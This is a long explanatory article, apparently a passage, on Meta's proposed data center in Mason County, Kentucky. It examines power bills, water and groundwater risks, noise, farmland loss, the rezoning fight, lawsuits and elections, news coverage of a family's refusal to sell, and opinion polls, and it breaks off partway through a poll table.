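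If these protections failed to cover $50 million a year in costs and East Kentucky Power's 570,000 customers split that amount equally, each would pay about $7 more a month. Tate's *Kentucky PSC approves East Kentucky Power rate increase* (2026) describes a similar increase for these customers of about $5 a month in May 2026, the cooperative's first since 2021. Meta's data center did not cause that increase by using power, since construction had not started.

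Large customers can also help by paying part of the cost of plants and lines that serve everyone. But Jacob Watson, who manages rates at East Kentucky Power, told the regulator not to expect bills to fall. He said a data center would probably make increases smaller and less frequent. Residents would find this benefit hard to see because they wouldn't know what their bills would otherwise have been.

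The energy commission says proposals in Virginia would raise residential bills by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, with data centers a significant cause. Virginia's renewable energy rules and its policy of letting large customers choose their supplier also contributed. Virginia had no specific protections before the data centers arrived, while East Kentucky Power had a tariff before it had a data center contract.

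Kentucky legislators failed to pass statewide protections in 2026, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's *Data center investment, ratepayer protections can both happen, state report argues*. Governor Andy Beshear then ordered data center companies to show that they would not hurt ratepayers (Parks, 2026, *Beshear orders data centers to prove they won't hurt Kentucky ratepayers*). Even with these safeguards, a small increase in bills seems quite possible, though a large one would probably happen only if Meta left early under a weak contract.

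### How much water the site might use

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Opponents say in an online petition, *Save Mason County*, that large data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day and that about 80% of it evaporates.

Those numbers are plausible for a building of this size. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. At full power, the first building would produce about 9.5 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing all of it by evaporation would take around 3.7 million gallons. If the site evaporated 80% of the water it took in, it would need about 4.7 million gallons a day.

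But the 2026 plans describe a sealed system that does not rely on evaporation. The same liquid circulates between the servers and outdoor coolers, and fans blow the heat into the air. The builder fills the pipes once and tops them up occasionally. If Meta builds this system, the petition's figure will be far too high.

A data center with a closed-loop cooling system can still use a lot of water. Such systems can recirculate the liquid that touches the equipment and still evaporate other water on hot days. Richland Today reports that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have a closed-loop system, and that the company expects the site to use 500 to 600 million gallons a year, mostly in warm months. That is more than three times what Meta's most water-intensive data center used at the time of its 2024 sustainability report. In El Paso, Texas, Meta is installing a closed-loop system designed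 to use no water for most of the year, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

If the estimate for Hyperion was for 2 gigawatts, Mason County's first building would use about 110 million gallons a year at the same rate, or an average of 300,000 a day. That is much less than 5 million a day, but well above zero. Residents need to know what the plans mean by "normal operation" and whether it includes a week of 95-degree weather.

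A Meta executive defended the Louisiana site by saying it would use roughly as much water as the 2,500 acres of irrigated cropland it replaced, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Meta leader addresses Louisiana data center water usage concerns*. The claim is believable, since 550 million gallons a year over that area is about eight inches of water. The same defence would not work in Mason County, where farmers mostly don't irrigate their hilly pasture, so any large water use would be new.

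The source of the data center's water may matter more to the neighbours than how much Meta uses. The Ohio River carries tens of billions of gallons a day past Maysville on average, so even 5 million gallons a day would be around a hundredth of a percent of its flow. Taking that much from local wells or the town's treated supply could cause serious shortages. Owen McNeill and Tyler McHugh told Niemeyer in 2025 that they had commitments to take "the bulk" of the project's water from the river.

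"The bulk" could mean 60% or 99%, so it doesn't settle how much water the data center would use. The October agreements provide money for water and wastewater works, but the WinCity Voices column lists water use among the major questions that remained afterwards. The county could ask for a daily limit on water use, a ban on pumping groundwater for cooling, and published meter readings, which a company planning to use almost no water should find easy to accept.

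Meta says it pays the full cost of the water and wastewater service its data centers require, Capacity reports. This protects residents' water bills but does not add to the groundwater supply.

Even if sealed cooling eliminates a data center's on-site water use, the power plants that supply it can still use a lot of water. Meta notes in its fact sheet on its Los Lunas, New Mexico, data center that renewable energy needs much less water than fossil fuels. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied the first building at 80% load, they would evaporate around 560 million gallons a year, about as much as Meta expects to use at Hyperion. That water might come from another county.

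### The Georgia well and the risk of contamination

The best-known complaint about water near a Meta site comes from Newton County, Georgia. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that after Meta began building about 1,000 feet from Beverly and Jeff Morris's home in 2018, the water pressure from their private well fell and sediment damaged their plumbing and appliances. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which concluded that the data center was unlikely to have affected their supply.

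The couple's suspicion is reasonable given the timing, but wells can fail for many reasons, and one household's experience isn't enough to identify the cause. Meta's study is better evidence about the area's groundwater, though the company had a stake in the result. The data center uses public water, so it probably did not drain the well by pumping groundwater nearby. Construction is a more plausible cause, because digging and blasting can shake sediment loose or change how water moves through rock.

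The Georgia case is therefore a better warning about building a data center than about cooling one. In Mason County, builders would disturb about 1,350 acres in phases and reuse nearly all the soil they dig up, according to the Ledger Independent's report on the rezoning application. Reusing the soil would avoid hauling many truckloads of it by road, but builders would still dig for years near people who may rely on wells.

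Testing those wells before construction starts in 2027 is a cheap precaution. An independent laboratory could record the depth, flow and sediment in each one, and Meta could agree to repair or replace any that deteriorated. Without such records, a farmer whose water turned brown in 2028 would have the same trouble proving the cause as the Morrises.

Bare and Huddleston also feared contaminated groundwater. Sealed cooling systems often contain antifreeze and chemicals that prevent corrosion, which could leak. In evaporative systems, the minerals and pollutants already in the water become more concentrated as it evaporates.

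Rolling Stone reported in 2025 on a case of this kind in Morrow County, Oregon, where farm fertiliser and other sources had polluted the groundwater with nitrates for decades. Amazon's data centers used some of that water for cooling, which left the nitrates more concentrated, and the wastewater was then spread on fields. Amazon disputed that its data centers had a significant effect. A data center can worsen existing pollution in this way, but a sealed cooling system would avoid most of the problem.

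Fuel is probably the clearest contamination risk. The energy commission says a common industry standard requires enough fuel on site to run a data center for 72 hours without the grid. If Meta met that standard with diesel generators, the first building would need about 2 million gallons. Double-walled tanks and leak detectors make a serious spill unlikely, but one could ruin a well for years. Batteries or gas generators would reduce the amount of diesel needed.

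Huddleston told People magazine that whatever came out of the data center would be poison. There is little evidence that Meta's site would normally release anything poisonous, and its neighbours include a landfill and a coal-fired power station, which are more obvious sources of pollution. Her fear is more reasonable if she meant accidents or air pollution. Backup generators produce exhaust, and extra demand for electricity could keep the Spurlock plant burning coal for more hours. That plant is being converted to also burn natural gas, which should reduce the harm.

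### Noise and wildlife

Sealed cooling usually needs more fans than evaporative cooling, which makes noise a bigger concern. The county's 50-decibel limit is about as loud as a quiet conversation or a refrigerator. A farm at night may be closer to 30 decibels. People generally hear an increase of 10 decibels as a doubling of loudness, so a data center within the limit could still sound about four times as loud at the edge of the site as a usual night there.

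Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 50 decibels at 750 feet would be about 38 at 3,000 feet. Noise from a row of fans fades more slowly, and hills or earth banks can block some of the sound. Low hums carry further and can bother people even when the average noise level is modest.

McHugh heard nothing when he stood within 100 feet of one of the company's existing buildings. Residents pointed to complaints in Northern Virginia, where McHugh said data centers were "stacked on top of each other". He is right that crowding makes noise worse, but Mason County could eventually have six very large buildings on one campus. Continuous noise measurements at the property line, published online, would be much more useful than either side's visits. They should include generator tests, which may be the loudest regular events.

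Grosser, whose grandson hunts deer and turkey on his farm, predicted that noise would wipe out the wildlife. That is probably too strong, since deer live near many roads and factories. Losing woods and pasture threatens the wildlife more than the noise does. McHugh said consultants had done a field study for the Indiana bat, an endangered species that roosts in trees.

### How much farmland the project takes

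The county approved rezoning the land in the application from agricultural to industrial use, Maysville Online reports. The latest US Department of Agriculture census, from 2022, counted about 12.4 million acres of farmland in Kentucky and 880 million nationwide. The table compares the planned 2,900-acre campus with those totals. For Mason County, it uses total land area, so the campus's share of the county's farmland would be somewhat higher than the table shows.

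| Area | Acres | Campus as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Mason County, all land | 154,000 | 1.9% |
| Kentucky, farmland | 12.4 million | 0.02% |
| United States, farmland | 880 million | 0.0003% |

Even these shares probably overstate the loss. Construction would disturb less than half of the campus, and Meta could rent some of the rest to farmers for hay or grazing.

The effect on the food supply would be tiny, though Huddleston is right that nobody can eat what a data center produces. Grosser keeps about 40 cattle on 250 acres. At that rate, the whole campus could support around 460 cattle, in a country with more than 80 million.

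Housing takes far more land than data centers do. American Farmland Trust, a conservation group, estimated that development took or broke up 11 million acres of American farmland and ranchland between 2001 and 2016, or about 2,000 acres a day. Scattered housing accounted for most of it. The entire Mason County campus equals about a day and a half of that loss. Kentucky's farmland shrank by roughly 546,000 acres between the 2017 and 2022 censuses, or around 300 acres a day, although some of that land stopped being farmed without being built on.

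Estimates of how much land data centers will need are still rough. Hines, a property company, estimates that they will need 40,000 acres worldwide over five years. That looks low, since fourteen campuses the size of Mason County's would use it all. If the United States built 100 gigawatts of new data centers, all on farmland, and each gigawatt took as much land as it would in Mason County, they would cover about 130,000 acres, or 0.015% of the country's farmland.

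Power generation could take more land than the data centers. Capacity reports that Meta plans to match all the electricity its Indiana campus uses with clean energy. Doing the same for the first Mason County building with solar power alone would take about 1,400 megawatts of panels. At seven acres per megawatt, they would cover around 10,000 acres, more than three times the area of the campus. Meta could put the panels in another state or on poor land, and sheep can graze between them, but panels built on farmland elsewhere could still add to the national loss of farmland.

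The local effects are much larger, because farmers depend on land near them. At $35,000 an acre, the rate the Grossers refused, owners of the 2,080 rezoned acres would receive about $73 million. If they spent a fifth of it on nearby farms at $6,000 an acre, they would buy about 2,400 acres. Federal law lets owners postpone capital gains tax by buying other property, but they must identify it within 45 days of the sale, so they would have a reason to hurry. These buyers could easily outbid a young farmer. Higher prices would help neighbours who wanted to sell but hurt anyone trying to start or expand a farm.

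Farmers who rent land could lose even more. Suppose a farmer owns 200 acres, rents another 300 and spends $60,000 a year on machinery, or $120 an acre. If her landlord sells to a data center, that cost rises to $300 an acre unless she can sell some equipment or find other fields. The Bullvine estimates that such land nets $150 to $400 an acre, so the extra $180 would take a large share of that. The sale might make her landlord a millionaire, but her own farm could stop being viable.

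Farms also share hay dealers, vets, repair shops and neighbours with spare equipment. A county can lose 2% of its land without losing these, but the lost land here would be concentrated in one area. Reese Burton, who spoke for her farming family at the December 2025 hearing, told the planning commission that "it's farmers like us who are going to have to deal with it", according to an LPM News story that Forward Kentucky excerpted. She was talking about water and power, but farmers would also have to deal with the loss of land, because they can't replace a field next door with one of the 880 million acres elsewhere.

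## Whether refusing to sell can stop a data center

Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare kept their 534 acres, but the project doesn't seem to have shrunk without that land. Kentuckians who have stopped a data center did it by persuading a county government to act, usually before the company had the zoning it needed.

### The site without the farm

Bare says the company redrew its plan around owners who were willing to sell. This is plausible but hard to check, because the first detailed public site plan appears to be the one in the March 2026 rezoning application, nearly a year after the company approached the family.

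The Ledger Independent reported that the plan puts the campus near Big Pond Pike, Germantown Road and Valley Pike Road. *Grassroots organization announces plans to file suit against Mason County data center* (Snyder, 2026) describes Bare as owning property "near the proposed site" and later introduces Alyssa Humphries as "another adjoining property owner". "Another" suggests that Bare's land also touches the site, but one word is weak evidence, and neither phrase gives a distance.

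The county rezoned 2,080 acres. Adding the family's 534 acres and the Grossers' 250 gives 2,864, very close to the 2,900-acre campus in the county's October summary. The company may therefore have originally wanted 2,900 acres and been able to get only 2,080. But the match could also be a coincidence. The county was still using the larger figure long after both families had refused, which would be odd if it included their farms.

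The company could do without the family's land. Its plan still has room for six buildings, and its 2.2-gigawatt power request did not shrink after the family refused. Construction would disturb about 1,350 of the site's 2,080 acres, leaving about 730 undisturbed, which is more than the company had tried to buy from the two women. Their refusal probably left the company with less buffer land and less freedom in arranging the site.

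The refusal may also have cost the company some money, since roads, pipes and cables would have to go around the farm. But even a $50 million detour would add only 0.5% to the $10 billion first phase, and the company saved the $26 million it had offered for the land.

### How many owners would have to refuse

Refusing to sell is much more likely to stop a developer that needs every farm in an area than one that can do without a few. The table shows the chance that a company gets enough land if it approaches 20 owners who each decide independently.

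| Chance that each owner refuses | Needs all 20 farms | Can do without 2 | Can do without 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 68% | 96% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 9% | 41% |
| 40% | less than 0.01% | 0.4% | 5% |

By October 2025, eighteen of the twenty Mason County landowners who received offers had signed, so about 10% refused. A flexible project nearly always goes ahead at that refusal rate. If 40% had refused, this one would probably have failed, or at least moved.

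Real farms are not interchangeable. An owner whose land holds the only good route to the power station could block a project alone, unless a utility could condemn a strip of it for a power line. Owners also influence each other's decisions. Someone who would rather have no data center than any amount of money may still sell if she expects the project to go ahead, because refusing would leave her with the noise and none of the money. Each owner who signs makes the project look more certain to those who haven't.

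Owners could try to solve this by agreeing to refuse together. The 30 farmers and landowners who met in a garage in July 2025 could have discussed this, but some had already signed contracts, and confidentiality clauses limited what they could tell each other. Owners would also have to keep to the agreement when offered $60,000 an acre.

### The rezoning

The company could not build on land that farmers were willing to sell until the county rezoned it from agricultural to industrial. The rezoning decision was the best chance for residents who owned none of the land to stop the project.

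The industrial development authority applied to rezone 28 parcels. According to the application, which the city released on March 12, the campus would have about 300 "badge-in" workers, of whom 100 would be full-time employees. The others would presumably be contractors or part-time staff. At the hearing two weeks later, the company's representatives gave a higher figure, around 400 operational jobs, Snyder reported.

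Kentucky law allows a county to change its zoning map on any of these grounds:

- The change agrees with the county's comprehensive plan, the document that sets out how it wants to develop.
- The existing zoning is inappropriate and the proposed zoning is appropriate.
- Major economic, physical or social changes in the area, which the plan did not anticipate, have substantially altered the area's basic character.

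Tanner Nichols, the company's lawyer, told the planning commission that job growth and a variety of businesses were a key part of the county's plan, WCPO reported. He said that even if the commissioners disagreed, they could approve the change because the economics of data centers had shifted so quickly since the county adopted the plan.

His fallback argument is weaker than the argument from the plan. Demand for data centers has changed, but the statute concerns changes in the area itself, and these parcels were still mostly farmland. A county that wants jobs can plausibly say that a large employer fits its plan.

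On March 25, at the local community college, Hank Graddy, the lawyer for the project's opponents, asked Nichols who the data center's builder was. Nichols would say only that it was "a Fortune 50 tech company". Graddy replied that he was entitled to cross-examine the builder.

Kentucky law gave Graddy some support. The state's courts treat the rezoning of particular properties as something like a trial, in which officials must weigh evidence and make findings, and opponents can normally challenge that evidence. But the applicant was the development authority, a local public body, so the company could say that it wasn't requesting anything. Zoning also governs how people use land, not who owns it, so a noise limit applies equally to Meta and to an unknown company.

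Much of the evidence, such as the noise model in the application, was predictions that residents could check only by comparing them with the builder's other sites.

Bare also spoke at the hearing. She said a good psychiatrist would warn that when someone wants a relationship but won't reveal who they are, "you are headed for trouble". Most of the other residents who spoke also opposed the project. Humphries expected years of construction noise and a drop in her property's value.

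Nichols said people would probably not learn the company's name until the county had approved the rezoning and the company had signed contracts to buy the 28 properties. The earlier contracts with owners took effect only if the project went ahead, so a vote against rezoning could have stopped all of those sales.

The Ledger Independent reported that the planning commission failed to make a recommendation after the hearings. Under Kentucky law, if a commission is deadlocked, the fiscal court can still approve a rezoning with a majority of all its members. Mason County's court has four members, so approval would take three votes. Three of the four had signed non-disclosure agreements about the project.

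The fiscal court gave final approval on May 22. At that meeting, Graddy argued that the project should not go ahead without a community benefits plan. "But what is the benefit to Mason County? And where is that in writing?" he asked, according to Snyder. The county did not approve written terms until October.

### The lawsuit

Max Moran started We Are Mason County as a Facebook group, taking the idea from We Are Oldham County, which was fighting a data center near Louisville. The group sued the county and its planning commission in March 2026, arguing that the county's zoning plan does not specify where data centers can go or how many there can be.

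This is a reasonable complaint about planning. The February ordinance set limits on noise and distance, but a county could follow it fully and still have data centers on far more land than residents expected. The complaint is less certain as a legal argument, because Kentucky courts generally treat a comprehensive plan as a guide and overturn a zoning decision only if officials exceeded their powers, denied people a fair hearing or lacked substantial evidence. A judge could easily decide that the plan left the matter to the fiscal court.

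The suit also came two months before the final vote. Opponents normally have 30 days to appeal a rezoning to the circuit court, so they would have had to file a new appeal or amend their case by late June to challenge the May decision.

No court appears to have blocked the project by early December, and the county went ahead with its agreements in October. A court win for the residents might not stop the project. Judges who find a flaw in a rezoning often send it back, and the fiscal court could then hold a better hearing and approve the same map. But a year's delay could matter to Meta, which is competing with other data centers for power.

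### What Meta still needs

Construction is due to start in summer 2027. Before then, Meta has to finish buying the land, and it or its suppliers will probably need most of the decisions below. The environmental permits are standard for this kind of site.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Contract for electricity | Public Service Commission |
| New power plants and major transmission lines | Public Service Commission |
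| Exemption from state sales tax | Kentucky Economic Development Finance Authority |
| Air permit for backup generators | Kentucky Division for Air Quality |
| Stormwater permit for earthmoving | Kentucky Division of Water |
| Filling streams or wetlands, if there are any on the site | US Army Corps of Engineers |
| Water supply | Western Mason Water District and the City of Maysville |
| Building permits | Local officials |

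The electricity contract is the most likely of these to cause serious trouble, because Meta can't run a data center without power. The environmental agencies usually attach conditions to a permit instead of refusing it, and Meta could afford the sales tax, though it might prefer to build elsewhere.

If the project falls through, the 28 parcels will stay zoned industrial unless the county changes them back. Another company could use the zoning that Meta's lawyer obtained.

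### What the voters could change

Mason County held its primary three days before the fiscal court's final vote on the rezoning. Moran ran for judge-executive as a Republican and lost to Eric Bach, 1,090 votes to 436, according to WCPO. Peggy Frame, the commissioner who had not signed a non-disclosure agreement, also received 436 votes. Bach had largely avoided taking a public position on the data center, according to WVXU's *The fight over data centers was front and center* (2026).

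Moran still believed that more than 80% of the county was against the project. His 22% of the vote doesn't refute this, because people had other reasons to choose a candidate, and Kentucky lets only registered Republicans vote in a Republican primary. At least 1,668 people voted in the Democratic primary that day and could not have voted for him. But if the data center had mattered to Republicans above everything else, he should have done better than a tie for second place.

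Bach then faced Owen McNeill, the Democratic judge-executive, in November. The mayor of Maysville, who had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, ran against an opponent of the data center. That race mattered partly because the city is one of the project's planned water suppliers.

The November results were bad for data center supporters across the state. *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (Sonka, 2026) reported that candidates who opposed data centers succeeded near proposed sites. In Burgin, a small city in Mercer County, council members were hurt by their support for data centers, according to *Burgin council members paid a price for their data center support* (Niemeyer, 2026). The statewide pattern doesn't establish how Mason County voted, and the county had already been an exception in May.

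Whoever won there takes office in January 2027, after the rezoning and the agreements with Meta. The fiscal court approved those agreements three weeks before election day. New officials could strictly enforce the noise limit and refuse to rezone more land for the campus. They might try to return the site to agricultural zoning before construction began, but Meta would almost certainly sue.

### How other places used their powers

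In March 2025, the developer Western Hospitality Partners announced a $6 billion data center in Oldham County, with eight buildings on 267 acres of farmland. According to Louisville Public Media's *Oldham County data center switches sites, reduces size amid local resistance* (2025), the developer applied as a "private utility", which would have let an appointed board approve the project without a rezoning vote by the elected fiscal court.

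Within weeks, thousands of people had joined We Are Oldham County. In June the developer moved the project to the site of a 30-acre drive-in cinema and reduced it to two buildings. Nate Oberg, who founded the group, called this a "slight victory" but kept campaigning because he feared that the moratorium the county was considering would not cover the new application. The fiscal court eventually passed a moratorium on all data center applications, and the developer gave up, WVXU reported.

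Opponents in Oldham County had some advantages over those in Mason County. They learned about the project while it still needed local approval, and the developer's attempt to avoid a rezoning vote gave them something specific to attack. In Mason County, most of the owners had signed months before the public hearing on the rezoning.

Mason Barnes, the judge-executive of Simpson County, thinks secrecy often has this effect. He told WVXU that companies win over a few local officials, and by the time everyone else finds out, "it's already too late to do anything about it". Barnes refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement with the developer of a proposed $5 billion data center. His county then passed a land-use ordinance, and the developer sued. Meade County's fiscal court unanimously passed an ordinance that blocked a data center in 2025.

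The city of Murray was writing zoning rules before anyone had proposed a data center there, according to Highland County Press' *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers*. Cave City, which has about 2,400 people, adopted a one-year moratorium after a developer approached local leaders. A moratorium gives a small government time to write rules, but a developer willing to wait can return when it expires.

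In September 2026, Woodford County became the first county in Kentucky to ban data centers permanently, citing farmland preservation (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*). A later fiscal court could still repeal the ban.

Later that month, officials in neighbouring Mercer County rejected regulations that would have allowed data centers next to a coal-fired power plant. No company had a proposal for the land, according to *Mercer County officials reject regulations to allow data centers* (Niemeyer, 2026). The rejection is weaker than a ban because a developer can ask for the same rules again, but that developer would have to persuade the county first.

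Courts may strike down bans on data centers. In Route Fifty's *Some Kentucky counties and cities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026), one Kentucky official said he supported rules to protect residents but did not think "you can outright ban a business".

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a very large data center. The developer and the landowners who wanted to sell sued, claiming the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township, which had little money for a long case, settled within weeks and let the project proceed. Construction has since begun.

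Michigan law prohibits completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and Kentucky's zoning law does not appear to have a clear equivalent. Woodford's ban may therefore be legally safer than Saline Township's vote was. A county that writes its rules before a company arrives is also in a better position than one that rejects a particular buyer, because it can more easily show that it treated everyone alike.

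### One farm, one county, one state

Huddleston could refuse to sell without getting permission, winning a vote or hiring a lawyer, and the county could not lawfully take her farm for Meta. A public decision against a data center is much harder to get, but it can also apply to land whose owners want to sell. If the fiscal court had rejected the rezoning, there would have been no data center next to Huddleston's farm, even though most of the owners who received offers had signed contracts.

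A county can also repeal a ban, and a farmer's heirs can sell. Selling development rights to a preservation trust, as the Pennsylvania farmer did, protects land better than a ban or a refusal to sell, because the restriction stays with the land when it changes hands. Huddleston and Bare could do the same if they want their land to remain a farm after they die, though it wouldn't protect them from the noise of a data center nearby.

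A county ban has much the same weakness as a private refusal, because the company can choose from many other counties. Utilities had as many as 30 data centers under discussion in the state by May (Niemeyer, 2026, *Utilities Report As Many As 30 Data Centers Under Discussion In Kentucky*). Only state lawmakers could set rules for every county at once.

WKU Public Radio (2025) reported that a Kentucky legislative task force on artificial intelligence met six times in the second half of 2025 and suggested considering minimum requirements for where data centers can go and policies on their power and water use. None of these suggestions became law in 2026, and a bill to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers' infrastructure died on the last day of the session.

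*Kentucky lawmakers expect to take another shot at a data center bill* (James, 2026) reports that lawmakers plan to try again in 2027, and that one was already working in November on what could become the main bill. The session should end by late March. Unless lawmakers declare an emergency, new laws take effect about 90 days later, around the time Meta plans to break ground in Mason County. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the rules applied to projects that already had their zoning.

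Representative Adam Moore's proposal might not have changed the outcome in Mason County, which already had hearings, an ordinance and a fiscal court vote. A compulsory ballot would have been a much bigger change.

Even a statewide ban would leave Meta free to build across the river in Ohio. The ban would not protect farmland there, but it would keep the campus farther from Huddleston's house, which she could not do by refusing to sell.

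## How typical the family is

*Kentucky Family Turns Down $26 Million To Build Data Center* (Tiarsmith, 2026) combined the family's refusal in one headline with a national poll finding that seven in ten Americans don't want a data center near them. The poll is sound, but it measures opposition to nearby data centers, not willingness to turn down an offer for one's own land. Most of the Mason County owners who received offers signed contracts to sell.

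### How the story spread

National news outlets covered the family months before it became famous. In an October 2025 article for NBC News, Kainz quoted Delsia Bare and reported that the family had signed a contract and then asked to be let out of it. In February 2026, Niamh Rowe wrote in the Guardian that Ida Huddleston had turned away two men who came to her door.

The story spread widely in March, when LEX 18 and Local 12 filmed the two women. People magazine's article that month, *Mother and Daughter Turn Down Over $26 Million to Sell Their Farms* (2026), took its quotations from LEX 18, its picture from LEX 18's TikTok account, and Huddleston's age from the Daily Mail. Fox News ran its version on March 24. By the end of the month, Ground News, a site that groups articles about the same event, had collected 36 under the heading *Kentucky Family Rejects $26 Million Bid to Sell Farm Land*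 (2026).

Many of these articles are based on the same short interviews. Two from the technology site Tom's Hardware, *Kentucky farm family rejects $26 million offer for 600 acres of land* and *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland*, are both based on Local 12's interview.

The August articles reused much of this material but added a few details. Gioino drew on an interview with People in which Bare talked about the contract. Tiarsmith reported that the family had joined a lawsuit to block the project, presumably the one the residents' group filed in March. He also quoted a religious reason Bare gave Fox Business, that she must "occupy" the land until Christ's return and would have to answer for it if she didn't.

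### What the retellings got wrong

The worst error was Mugglehead's headline, *Kentucky farmers shutter AI data centre project by rejecting US$26M property offer*, because the project went ahead on other owners' land. Gioino reported the outcome correctly under the subheading "The project will go on".

Some versions also gave the date of the report as the date of the refusal. Ground News's summary dates the refusal to Tuesday, March 24, the day Fox News published its article, but the two women had turned the offer down months earlier. A reader who believed the later date would think the company had just lost its site, when it had already applied to rezone a different one.

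The signed contract was also missing from LEX 18's March report, which said Bare had "declined to sell" without mentioning that she had first agreed to. NBC News had reported the agreement five months earlier.

Other mistakes appeared as more outlets covered the story. We Got This Covered's *A Mason County farmer has rejected $26M to join the fight* placed the farm in "Marysville" and gave the half that the company wanted as 1,200 acres, which is the size of the whole farm. In Jordan, Roya News' *Family Rejects $26 Million Offer for a ‘Shocking’ Reason* (2026) called the women "Hadleston" and "Barr" and gave the acreage as 900.

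Misspelt names do little harm, but the errors about the contract and the outcome make refusing look easier and more effective than it was.

### Other offers

Articles about the family often mention a few other farmers who refused. The table adds what is known about the size of their land.

| Owner | What happened | Total | Acres | Per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huddleston and Bare, Kentucky | Refused, after Bare had signed | $26.5 million | 534 | $49,600 |
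| The Grossers, Kentucky (reports differ) | Refused | Nearly $8 million to $10 million | 250 | $35,000 to $40,000 |
| Mervin Raudabaugh, Pennsylvania | Refused | $15.7 million | 261 | $60,000 |
| Raudabaugh, to a farmland trust | Sold development rights only | Just under $2 million | 261 | About $7,600 |
| A farmer in Mishicot, Wisconsin | Reportedly refused | $70 to $80 million | Unknown | Unknown |

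Raudabaugh had farmed outside Harrisburg for more than six decades. The Lancaster Farmland Trust bought his development rights in December 2025, according to *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026).

The Wisconsin case is much less certain. Rowe wrote that a farmer turned down $80 million in January 2026. WNCY, a Wisconsin radio station, reported an offer of $70 to $80 million to a Mishicot farmer, for a project seeking up to 6,000 acres. That acreage is for the whole project, so it can't be used to calculate the offer per acre for this farm. Eighty million dollars would buy about 1,330 acres at Raudabaugh's $60,000 an acre, or about 670 at the $120,000 an acre that Rowe says some owners have refused.

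Landowners who sell get less attention than those who refuse. One couple reportedly sold a struggling farm for $22 million, almost exactly what the company offered Bare. Nargi reports that developers are paying $150,000 an acre for farmland in Ohio and $400,000 in Utah, far more than anyone is known to have offered in Mason County. A Michigan farmer who sold for what he called an "astronomical" sum told Nargi that his neighbours no longer wave at him.

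### Why these cases can't give a refusal rate

Farm Policy News claimed a trend in its headline, "Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land", and Rowe wrote much the same. Both base the claim on a handful of refusals. Darbro, writing for a University of Chicago site, more cautiously treats the family's story as a sign of growing apprehension in rural communities.

The number of refusals could easily rise while the refusal rate falls. If developers make 100 offers one year and owners refuse 10, and the next year they make 1,000 and owners refuse 50, reporters will have five times as many refusals to write about, even though the rate will have dropped from 10% to 5%. To know whether farmers are "increasingly" refusing, someone would have to count the offers, and nobody seems to be counting them.

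The offers are also private. Many sellers are bound by confidentiality agreements, and others would rather not talk. *In a Wisconsin land rush, data centers made them millionaires*, a report by Kertscher and Kiefer in Insight on Business, looks at landowners who sold. Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, told the reporters that the sellers there were humble and did not want publicity.

An owner who refuses to sell often wants publicity because she is trying to stop the project, and her refusal makes a better story than a sale would. Tangermann's *Farmer Hailed as Hero for Rejecting Huge Payment* quotes an admirer calling Raudabaugh "a real hero in these gutless times".

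News stories can mislead readers about how often owners refuse if reporters are more likely to cover refusals than sales. Suppose 1,000 owners get offers, and 900 sell while 100 refuse. If reporters write about one in ten refusals and one in a hundred sales, they will produce ten stories about refusing and nine about selling. Someone who reads them all will think that about half of owners refuse, when only 10% do.

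Readers could also easily count the same refusal more than once. Raudabaugh, for example, appears in articles by Rowe, Ma and Tangermann and in AgWeb's *Land Rush*.

Tyler McHugh's figure for Mason County, eighteen contracts from twenty offers, is more useful because it includes the people who said yes. But Rowe reported that at least five of Huddleston's neighbours had refused outright. McHugh may have counted only formal offers and missed owners who said no at the first phone call. If all five were outside his twenty, and the Huddleston contract was one of his eighteen, then 8 of 25 owners ended up refusing. That is 32%, compared with 10% in McHugh's count, but still a minority. Both figures cover only one county, where owners signed without knowing who the buyer was.

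### What better evidence would look like

Land records can show what buyers paid, but on their own they can't show how many owners turned down an offer, because a refusal leaves no deed. Kertscher and Kiefer's report used Racine County's property records to estimate that Microsoft had spent roughly $260 million on land for one Wisconsin site. Kentucky deeds generally have to state the price, so Mason County residents should be able to see what their neighbours received once Meta completes its purchases.

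A survey could show how typical the family is. Farm managers in Illinois already answer survey questions about land agreements for wind and solar power, according to AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026). The same survey could ask how many data center offers their clients had received, at what price, and what the clients decided. If the answers were anonymous, managers might also disclose some details that are otherwise kept secret.

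Existing surveys of farmers are relevant but don't show how typical the family is. *Why U.S. Farmers Own Farmland and What They Expect for Land Values* (Langemeier and Colussi, 2026) draws on responses from about 400 American farmers, who own land for income, as an investment, and for family or sentimental reasons. Huddleston's attachment to her farm is therefore a familiar motive, but a farmer who owns land for sentimental reasons could still sell it at eight times the local price.

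### The poll behind "seven in ten"

For *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone from March 2 to 18, 2026, and asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Gallup found that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Only 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant in their area.

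Mentioning AI probably didn't affect the answers much. For *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April. It tested its questions with and without the term, and the results for local construction barely changed. Distance made more difference, with 53% opposed to building data centers nationally, 65% locally, and 73% to 74% on property near their own homes.

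Other polls have found less opposition. In August, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) put it at 46%. ITIF is a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, but its result is closer to Gallup's than it looks because more than a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center, compared with 3% who gave Gallup no opinion. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) also found many people unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. The newest poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, surveyed 1,045 likely voters in mid-November.

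The last column of the table leaves out people who didn't take a side.

| Poll, 2026 | Oppose locally | Support locally | Opposed, among those who took a side |
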